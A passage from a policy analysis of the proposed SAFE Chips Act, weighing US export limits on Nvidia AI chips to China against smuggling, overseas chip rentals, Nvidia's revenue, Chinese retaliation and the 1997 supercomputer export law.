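Selling Blackwells would have had a larger effect. IFP calculated that a training cluster of B30As, the weaker Blackwell that Nvidia proposed for China, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful American one. B30A sales would have cut the American advantage from 31 times to 4 times in a conservative scenario, and given China a slight lead in the most aggressive one.

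McGuire estimated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. McGuire used the high scenario for Chinese production here to avoid overstating the effect of American sales.

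Neither forecast came true, because China's government restricted the imports. At most about 110,000 H200s reached Chinese customers in the first year. McGuire had said that China's earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. That now looks less likely, because China also restricted the H200 after the United States approved its sale.

Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued that the important question was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so the 110,000 chips equal about an eighth of Huawei's expected 2026 output. The roughly 1 million that American officials had licensed would have exceeded that output, and 3 million would have been more than three times as much.

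The SAFE Chips Act would therefore have made only a modest difference to China's computing power in its first year. It would matter much more if China's government let its companies buy the chips freely.

### Does more computing power produce better AI?

AI companies need chips to train models, test new designs and training methods, and serve customers. OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also argued that a national lead in chips can reinforce itself, because better products bring in revenue that pays for more research. According to McGuire, the computing power that developers use to train a leading model has grown about fourfold each year since 2018.

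Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. McGuire reported that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Emerging Technology Observatory's study of Chinese debate about the H200, found similar admissions in official media, including a July 2025 interview in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily acknowledging that the American chips open to China could not meet the training needs of the largest models. A company might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product, but party media have little reason to publicize China's dependence on American chips.

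The main objection is that Chinese developers have produced strong models anyway. A May 2025 RAND analysis found that they were closing the gap with American models despite having less computing power. In November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* described Chinese developers' ability to build competitive models at much lower cost as a key advantage. That month the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The company said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

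These results show that model quality doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. If it did, Chinese models would be far behind. But Chinese developers still depend on American technology despite their efficiency. Developers trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Weak export controls also contributed to DeepSeek's early success by letting it buy the H800. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that export controls could still help the United States but would at best slow and disrupt China's efforts.

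Some of the efficiency also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers distill American models, which suggests that those models are still better and gives American companies another way to slow their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their safeguards against distillation. A person who spoke to The Business Times said this was part of the reason Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release.

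Efficient methods also help companies that have more chips. If a new technique halves the computing power a model needs, an American company with ten times as many chips as a Chinese developer can still run ten times as many experiments with it. Chinese developers gain on their rivals only if they keep the technique to themselves or use it better.

None of these estimates measures the military part of the sponsors' argument, which is harder to test. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that armed forces need physical possession of chips for autonomous weapons and fast battlefield decisions, but can use rented ones for intelligence analysis. The Chinese military could probably meet its most urgent needs from Huawei's output, since the government can direct chips to priority users. A sales ban would be more likely to slow the development of general-purpose models that military systems might later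 use than to stop a particular weapon.

### Smuggled chips

China has much more computing power than Chinese production and legal imports can explain. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated in 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (likely range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or roughly a seventh of the world total.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
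|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies designed | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented outside China | 1,026,000 |

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. He and Zakaria didn't share figures until they had finished, but Corvino acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. Smuggled and rented chips, the least certain parts of Zakaria's estimate, make up just over half of it.

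The most detailed study of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a higher figure. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This figure combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts with publicly alleged cases, adjusts for false reports and chips that never arrived, and scales up the result on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold. ChinaTalk's smuggling figure isn't fully independent of this one, because both studies drew on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security.

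The cases on Epoch AI's list come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. In the larger case, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, in connection with $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that the employees sent servers to a company that couldn't have used so many, and that brokers then diverted most of them to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace about $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025.

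The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs after its founding in 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 were mostly Blackwells, with the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. The gap doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Epoch AI allowed that none of them may have reached China. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

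No court had ruled on most of these allegations when Epoch AI compiled its list. In one case that ended in a plea deal, only 1,776 chips were believed to have reached China. But trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

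Smuggled chips are probably less useful than legal ones. Nvidia won't service them, which makes a large cluster harder to keep running. But many are Blackwells, which are more powerful than any chip China can buy legally.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data center. In Malaysia, for example, the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report that The Business Times cited. Until November 2026, such rentals were generally legal.

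No one knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because cloud companies don't publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the number that Chinese customers could in theory have rented. King calculated it by taking the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting those that weren't available to rent, including the ones leading American AI companies were using. The lower figure is the total of rentals reported in the press, which King thought was closer to the truth. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at about 1 million.

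Evidence suggests that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubted that such training was possible because of delays in sending data over long distances. But a training run sends most of its data between chips in the same data center, so the distance to the customer shouldn't matter much.

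Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their own data centers abroad. The Trump administration's May 2025 announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule appeared to allow such sales, until BIS (2026) corrected that impression in guidance a year later. No one has published a count of the chips that went to these companies during that year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

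The guidance let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they already had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that it didn't define "bona fide".

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS began restricting rentals on 19 November 2026, when its rule on data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies took effect. The rule regulates the supply of chips to those data centers rather than each rental. If a Malaysian cloud company wanted to buy 20,000 Blackwells and rent most of them to ByteDance, the seller would probably have to apply for a license first.

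*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a CFR fellow who suggested that BIS had not written the rule, which would be unusual. How much the rule restricts will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and whether data centers report their customers honestly. A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting small amounts from many providers or using a front company.

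Early reports suggest the rule will slow some Chinese developers. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026, but the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

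The reports came from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cutoff, but the rule covers the supply of chips and may still allow some existing rentals. Still, Moonshot's forecast is some of the most direct evidence available that losing access to American chips would delay Chinese models. It also suggests that efficient methods haven't removed the need for large numbers of chips.

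The rental market may have reacted as well. By late November, data centers in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a Blackwell B300 had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, according to figures in The Business Times. The 7% drop is small and could have other causes.

### Which routes would the SAFE Chips Act close?

The SAFE Chips Act would stop licensed sales of advanced chips, including sales to Chinese companies' data centers abroad. It would do little about smuggling and would not cover rentals.

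| Route | Estimated size | Effect of the SAFE Chips Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200 sales to China | At most about 110,000 chips in the first year | Commerce would have to refuse new licenses |
| Sales to Chinese companies' data centers abroad | Unknown | Commerce would have to refuse licenses |
| H20 sales | About 224,000 H100-equivalents by April 2025, according to ChinaTalk | Probably still legal with a license |
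| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI | Already illegal |
| Rentals outside China | Probably about 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents | Not covered |

The bill would most clearly affect sales to Chinese companies' data centers abroad. In 2025, an announcement about a different rule created doubt about whether these sales needed a license. The bill would write the license requirement into law and make the Commerce Department deny every application.

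Smuggling chips is already illegal, and the bill wouldn't fund more inspectors or require chipmakers to track their products. It could make smuggling more profitable by ending legal sales. Epoch AI attributed part of the growth in smuggling during 2025 to tighter export controls, including the license requirement for the H20. The bill's effect on smuggling might be small, because China's government let in so few H200s that most buyers already could not rely on legal imports.

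If the bill were the only restriction, rentals would be the larger gap. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H200s could rent more powerful Blackwells in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule now closes part of that gap, but BIS could weaken or withdraw it at any time, even during the 30 months in which the bill would freeze the limits on chip sales.

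## What would a ban cost American companies and US influence?

A ban on the H200 would have cost Nvidia roughly 8% of its revenue over the past year if Chinese companies had bought every chip that American officials licensed. They bought far fewer because China's government restricted imports, so the actual loss would have been under 1%. The loss of American influence is harder to estimate because it depends on whether Chinese developers would move permanently to Huawei's chips and software, and on how China's government would respond.

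Opponents of a ban argue that it would help Huawei as well as reduce American sales. If Nvidia can't sell to Chinese developers, Huawei will, and the money will pay for Huawei's next chips. Developers who use those chips will also find faults in Huawei's software and write tools for it, which will make it more attractive to other customers. Chinese AI models have users around the world, and if the models run best on Huawei's chips, foreign customers may buy the chips too. Washington would also lose leverage, because threatening to withhold American chips wouldn't work if China no longer needed them.

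Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter ending in July 2026 that its exclusion from China had already "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems." Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same argument for at least a year. The day before senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, he warned in Washington that export curbs would ultimately harm US influence around the world, according to The National (2025). The Trump administration used similar reasoning to defend the H200 sales.

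### Lost revenue and research spending

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so losing a large market could leave less money for the next generation of chips. The table compares Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China with its total revenue and its research spending. The research spending figures come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. The last row uses the July 2026 report.

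| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% | $13.4 billion |

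These figures cover the license requirement imposed on the H20 in April 2025. China's share fell by more than half that year, while research spending rose 43%. The figures start in 2023, so they don't show China's share before the first chip controls in October 2022.

The figures are an imperfect guide to chip sales in China because they go by the location of the customer's headquarters. They can include chips that a Chinese company installs in Malaysia, but they leave out chips it buys through a Taiwanese server maker. They also include gaming cards. Nvidia's report for the quarter ending in April 2026 gives a cleaner comparison. The company shipped no Hopper-generation data-center products to China that quarter, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier, but its research spending still rose 58%.

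Nvidia might have grown even faster with sales to China, so its growth elsewhere doesn't prove that losing them was harmless. Selling 1 million H200s there at an assumed $30,000 each would have brought in $30 billion, compared with total revenue of about $362 billion in the four quarters to October 2026. One million is the most that the reported licenses would have allowed, and it may be too high because Nvidia describes the licensed amounts as "small."

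In the first half of 2026, Nvidia spent 7.5% of its revenue on research. At that rate, $30 billion in extra sales would have added a little over $2 billion to a research budget of about $27 billion a year. Nvidia could easily have found that money elsewhere, since it spent $39.8 billion buying back its own shares in the same six months, about three times its research spending.

The licensed sales were also less profitable than Nvidia's other business. The company said it had been unable to pass any of the 25% tariff on to Chinese customers. Nvidia makes 75 cents in gross profit on an average dollar of sales, and the tariff would take a third of that if it applied to the full sale price.

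Nvidia now assumes that it will sell no data-center computing products in China. It left those sales out of its $108 billion revenue forecast for the quarter ending in October 2026, then brought in $115.8 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that the company made the same assumption in its next forecast, of $130 billion, and that its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

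Nvidia argues more persuasively that controls make it riskier to develop new chips, because the rules may change before a product is ready. It wrote off $4.5 billion on the H20 after the United States restricted that chip, and another $0.4 billion on the H200 as Chinese demand for it fell. But a fixed ban would reduce this risk. If the SAFE Chips Act had been law, Nvidia would have had no reason to build H200s for China.

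The loss could be larger than these figures. If China opened its market and bought 3 million H200s in a year, the number in one Council on Foreign Relations scenario, the sales would come to about $90 billion at the same assumed price, or a quarter of Nvidia's recent annual revenue. AMD is much smaller than Nvidia and might find a lost market harder to replace.

### Would sales to China displace American orders?

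Nvidia would lose less from a ban if it could sell the same chips to customers elsewhere, or use the same factory capacity to make chips for them. The same possibility underlies the complaint that sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why Nvidia "wants to favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies" that need the chips (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*). Nvidia has denied depriving American customers.

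Supply was tight when the senators introduced the bill. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia (2025) had quoted Huang saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out." The company still reported some supply constraints in its July 2026 accounts. An American customer waiting for a Blackwell might not want an H200 instead, but the two chips compete for some of the same inputs. Both need high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and silicon from closely related manufacturing processes at TSMC.

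A Blackwell B300 contains two logic dies, each about the size of the H200's single die. By a rough calculation, Nvidia could therefore have used the silicon in 1 million H200s to make about 500,000 B300s, or 8% of the chips that Epoch AI expected it to produce in 2026. It could have made about 300,000 B300s from the silicon in the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November. If American buyers could have used that capacity, the failed sales left both countries with fewer working chips.

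However, factories may not have been the main obstacle, since Nvidia also warned that customers might delay purchases because they lacked finished data centers, electricity or financing. An American company with nowhere to install a chip loses nothing when Nvidia sells one to China. Nvidia doesn't publish its order backlog by customer, so outsiders can't tell how often each problem held up an American order. The January 2026 rule required exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders, but the government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check this.

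The revenue argument against a ban and the displacement argument for it are strongest under opposite supply conditions. During a shortage, a ban would cost Nvidia little because other customers would buy the chips. When Nvidia has capacity to spare, a ban would cost it money, but sales to China would take nothing from American buyers. Opponents therefore overstate Nvidia's losses if they count every Chinese order as lost revenue during a shortage, and supporters exaggerate the benefit to American companies if they assume those companies would otherwise have bought every chip sold to China.

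### How software ties developers to Nvidia

The argument about influence rests largely on CUDA, the software that Nvidia supplies for programming its chips. Instead of programming a chip directly, most developers describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a library of ready-made routines. Nvidia has spent years tuning CUDA's routines to run quickly on each generation of its hardware. Other Nvidia software coordinates the thousands of chips in a training cluster.

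Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is called CANN. A developer who moves a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to replace the CUDA routines, rewrite any custom code that depends on them and check that the new system gives the same results. If the developer only wants to run a common model, the framework handles much of this work. Training a large new model is harder, because a small fault in one routine or one connection can ruin weeks of work. DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, which suggests that such training is difficult in practice.

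The switching cost protects Nvidia as long as Chinese developers keep using its chips. Once they switch, they have less reason to come back. Their switching could also strengthen Huawei, since each large customer that reports faults and contributes code makes it easier for the next one to switch. Nvidia is particularly concerned about open models, which anyone can download. It told investors that demand for its products could fall if developers ran these models mainly on competitors' hardware.

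A ban on H200 sales wouldn't cut Chinese developers off from CUDA, though. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that about two-thirds of Chinese companies' computing power comes from imported, smuggled or rented chips, most of them presumably Nvidia's. The SAFE Chips Act would still let Nvidia sell gaming cards that run CUDA, and probably the H20. It wouldn't cover rented chips, although the November 2026 rule on remote access may push some renters toward Huawei.

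Selling the H200 didn't guarantee dependence either. The United States can offer chips, but it can't make China's government accept them.

David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, disputes that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is a good measure of American influence. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States should also want its cloud services, AI models and applications to succeed around the world. Selling chips to China could help Nvidia but hurt other American companies. Alibaba, for example, could use Nvidia's chips to build a better cloud service and take business from Amazon or Microsoft in other countries.

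Opponents also worry that controls drive away customers outside China. Nvidia says some have already designed American chips out of their products to avoid the rules. But its accounts show little sign of a broad retreat. Revenue from customers based outside China more than doubled, from $77.2 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026 to $165.4 billion a year later. Some customers may still be keeping Nvidia only until they have a good alternative, which wouldn't show up in sales figures until they switched.

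For now, Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, so it is unlikely to replace Nvidia abroad. The danger opponents describe would become more serious if Huawei overcame its memory shortage. Current sales figures can't show whether Chinese developers would then return to American chips.

### Would a ban speed up China's chip industry?

If a ban made Chinese companies spend more on domestic chips, that spending should rise when American sales stop and slow when they resume. Monthly figures for spending on Chinese AI chips don't seem to exist. The closest substitutes are estimates of Huawei's output and the money in China's national chip investment funds, which cover the whole chip industry.

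| Period | American data-center chips for China | China's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to October 2022 | Generally open to commercial buyers | State funds of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion yuan in 2019 |
| October 2022 to April 2025 | Weaker chips such as the H800 and H20 on sale for much of the period | A third fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024; Huawei stockpiled foreign-made dies and memory |
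| April to July 2025 | H20 sales blocked as well | Too short a period to separate in annual figures |
| August 2025 to November 2026 | H20, then H200, available under license | Officials steered buyers to Chinese chips; Epoch AI expected Huawei's output to rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026 |

China was investing heavily long before the United States restricted AI chips and didn't stop when American sales resumed. This supports Feith's argument that the drive for self-reliance comes from Chinese policy. Feith also pointed out that China came to dominate industries such as solar power, batteries and high-speed rail, or to make its own products in them, without facing comparable American controls.

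But the table can't show that controls had no effect. The largest fund came after the 2022 restrictions, as opponents would expect. Chip factories also take years to build, so Huawei's output in 2026 partly reflects decisions made before the H200 went on sale. And the United States changed its rules so often that Chinese planners had good reason to keep investing even when they could buy American chips.

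A ban's effect on Chinese private companies may matter more than its effect on the Chinese government. Chinese leaders would probably fund a domestic chip industry in any case, but Alibaba and Tencent have often preferred Nvidia's chips, and a ban would give them a reason to place large orders with Huawei. Those orders would raise Huawei's profits at once, though they might not raise its output much while high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

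Feith argued that loosening controls would "subsidize" China's efforts to make its own chips. That may be true of chipmaking equipment, which Chinese factories can use to expand. The argument is less convincing for finished chips, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 may buy fewer chips from Huawei.

Some opponents also argue that China is catching up so fast that the United States may as well sell to it. Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race," then revised this to "nanoseconds behind." But the Washington think tank FDD (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a lack of advanced chips was the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI.

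The argument that Huawei is catching up is in tension with the argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Developers wouldn't stay dependent for long if Huawei's chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, and a ban would hurt China if they were much worse. Opponents can reconcile the two arguments by saying that China depends on Nvidia now but would learn to do without it under a ban. That is plausible, but opponents who say so concede that a ban would slow China down in the meantime.

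### How could China retaliate?

China's government has publicly objected to bills like this one. In July 2026, after reports that the Senate would add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill, a Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. He also told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The statement Chow quoted didn't threaten a specific countermeasure.

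China has strong ways to retaliate. In December 2024, the day after the Biden administration announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths.

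The second episode suggests that retaliation can work. Under the Busan truce, both countries postponed their measures. Feith told the Senate that the administration had shelved the subsidiaries rule after China threatened retaliation, and that companies on the list could again buy through affiliates that weren't on it. The countries were also fighting over tariffs, so the rule was probably not the only reason for China's move.

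China can also pressure American companies directly. In September 2025, its antitrust regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had violated the terms China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. According to Nvidia, the regulator objected that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker products to comply with US controls. A final ruling could bring fines or restrictions on Nvidia's remaining business in China. Even unsuccessful bills can provoke a response. Nvidia said China's government questioned the H20's security after American lawmakers proposed mandatory features for exported chips.

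Supporters would answer that dropping controls under threat encourages more threats. China might also have less reason to retaliate against an H200 ban than against the subsidiaries rule, since its own officials have blocked most H200 imports. But the SAFE Chips Act would also stop sales to Chinese companies' data centers abroad, which could matter more. And because the bill has no waiver, the President couldn't end a dispute by approving some of the banned sales.

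Past disputes show that China can harm industries well beyond chipmaking, though they don't show how it would respond to a permanent ban. Makers of cars, weapons and electronics all use rare-earth magnets, so a serious cutoff could cost the United States far more than Nvidia's lost sales.

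## Should Congress or the executive branch set the limits?

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but Congress has handed most decisions about chip exports to the executive branch. If Congress wrote the limits into law, a President would find it harder to trade them away, but officials would also find it harder to correct them. In 1997 Congress wrote a speed threshold for computer exports into law, and ordinary desktop computers exceeded it within a few years.

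### Where the power comes from

Congress has the power to regulate foreign commerce and to impose taxes and duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that Congress has delegated parts of both powers. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the President control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it names few products itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4814* (2023), federal departments approve the criteria for adding items to the control list or removing them, so officials chose the current limits on AI chips.

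Congress can take back the power to set export limits that it delegated to the executive branch. The SAFE Chips Act would do this for one class of chips, and the main dispute is whether that would be wise.

### The case for limits in law

In December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told lawmakers how he and Trump had negotiated the government's share of H200 sales to China. Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. The SAFE Chips Act would have barred those sales if it had been law.

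Payments can also affect which sales officials approve. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the earlier H20 arrangement could set a precedent that would give the government a reason to license technology that improved China's AI (Axios, *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal*, 2025).

Foreign governments can bargain over export controls too. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in September 2026 that Congress should legislate AI export policy rather than leave it to talks with China that included technology executives, Roll Call reported. A fixed ban might even strengthen a President's position in such talks, because China would gain less by threatening a President who could not lift it. China could still pressure Congress.

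A statute would also bind later officials. BIS can change a rule the day it publishes a new one, while changing a law takes both chambers of Congress and usually the President. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the administration restricted the H20, started licensing it again and then created a way to sell the much more powerful H200 to China. Companies could plan more easily around a law, although the SAFE Chips Act would settle only which chips they couldn't sell there.

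### The case for discretion

Chip designs change quickly, and BIS can respond faster than Congress. BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, when Congress had gone almost a year without passing the SAFE Chips Act. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang.

BIS isn't always quick, though. It took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 in China, and then another 18 months to restrict the H20.

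The need for speed is also a weaker argument against this bill than against a law that stops officials from tightening controls. Under the SAFE Chips Act, BIS could still use its ordinary powers against a new chip or smuggling route. But it could not loosen the bill's limits for 30 months, even to fix a mistake. For example, if the bill turned out to bar AMD's MI308, which its sponsors apparently didn't intend, only Congress could correct the error during that period.

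Presidents also use export controls to win concessions from other countries, as Trump did in the Busan truce. Supporters of presidential discretion can call the truce a useful bargain, while those who want a statute can cite it as proof that Presidents will trade security rules for economic relief.

Congress could also leave licensing to officials but review their decisions. The AI OVERWATCH Act would adopt this approach. A House committee approved the approach for chip sales in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

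### The 1997 law on computer exports

The closest precedent for the SAFE Chips Act began with an earlier dispute over China. In January 1996, the Clinton administration raised the computer speeds above which exporters needed a license to sell abroad. It sorted countries into four tiers, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 1998), and put China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the third.

Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a license to sell computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in third-tier countries, or faster than 7,000 MTOPS to other buyers there. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes early problems with the system: Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons center, and American officials found a Sun Microsystems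 computer at a Chinese military research institute.

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 1998. Clinton had twice threatened a veto but signed the act on 18 November 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

The law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to four other agencies. Any of the five agencies could object within 10 days, and the exporter would then need a license, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998), as BIS was then called, applied the notice requirement to computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS.

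GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* found that the agencies had let exporters proceed without a license on most of 938 proposed sales to buyers they believed were civilian. The law also required Commerce to check on each computer after delivery, but by the time of the audit, it had completed only 104 of the 390 checks required for computers exported in fiscal 1998.

The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS notice threshold, but he had to send Congress a report and then wait six months. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, how armed forces could use them, and what that would mean for American security. Clinton raised the notice threshold to 6,500 in February 2000 and to 12,500 that August. The level at which an exporter needed a license rose even faster.

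| Date announced | License needed for civilian buyers in third-tier countries above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the threshold that Congress had set in 1997.

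The threshold rose partly because computers got faster, but also because the White House wanted looser controls. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that Clinton's July 1999 report to Congress didn't fully meet the law's requirements, but the threshold still rose. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe GAO's broader complaint that officials made decisions based on how widely available the computers were, without properly assessing the security risks. Requiring a President to explain a change therefore gave Congress limited control over it.

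Congress shortened the wait for a new threshold from six months to 60 days in October 2000. Replacing MTOPS as the measure proved harder. GAO objected that the measure ignored how quickly a computer retrieved data from memory and how its processors were connected. Two other expert groups, one of which advised the Pentagon, also recommended abandoning it.

In January 2001, Clinton said he favored ending the controls on fast computers but had to keep them because of the 1997 law. He recommended that the next administration seek its repeal. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207. As late as June 2017, President Trump signed a memorandum assigning the Commerce Secretary to prepare the reports to Congress.

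### How far does the comparison hold?

If the 1997 law had included a 30-month freeze, the freeze would have ended in May 2000. Clinton's first increase in the notice threshold took effect about 26 months after the law passed, so the freeze would have delayed it by less than four months. A freeze that started in February 2000 would have mattered much more, because the license threshold rose more than 15-fold over the next 25 months, from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS.

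The SAFE Chips Act is much stricter than the 1997 law, which let most sales proceed after a short review. But it is less likely to cover ordinary products as they get faster. The 1997 threshold applied to any digital computer, while the SAFE Chips Act exempts chips that companies neither design nor market for data centers.

Foreign competition is harder to compare. In the 1990s, Japan also made supercomputers, so American companies could argue that controls only sent customers elsewhere. China's main alternative now is Huawei, whose Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which implies a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 7,900. The bill would bar sales of American chips starting at a TPP of 4,800, so American companies couldn't sell China some chips that are slower than one Huawei already makes. The sponsors' case for the limit therefore depends on how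 few chips Huawei can produce.

The 1997 law required the President to report on foreign supply before raising the threshold. The Senate bill requires a briefing, but it wouldn't have to cover whether China could make similar chips or buy them elsewhere.

The SAFE Chips Act avoids one weakness of MTOPS by adding tests for memory speed and links between chips. But like MTOPS, it doesn't prevent buyers from connecting slower hardware to make more powerful systems. A House committee found in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this with computers, and a Chinese company could do the same with H20s.

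The 1997 law also suggests that the parts of the bill with no end date could cause more trouble than the 30-month freeze. Commerce could eventually change the numbers with a committee vote. But the bill locks in the method of calculating TPP in effect the day before enactment and doesn't clearly let officials replace it. If chip designs made TPP misleading, Commerce might need Congress to act, as officials needed it to with MTOPS.

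### Can the government charge for access to China?

Even broad executive discretion is subject to two legal limits on charging for exports. Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from ..."

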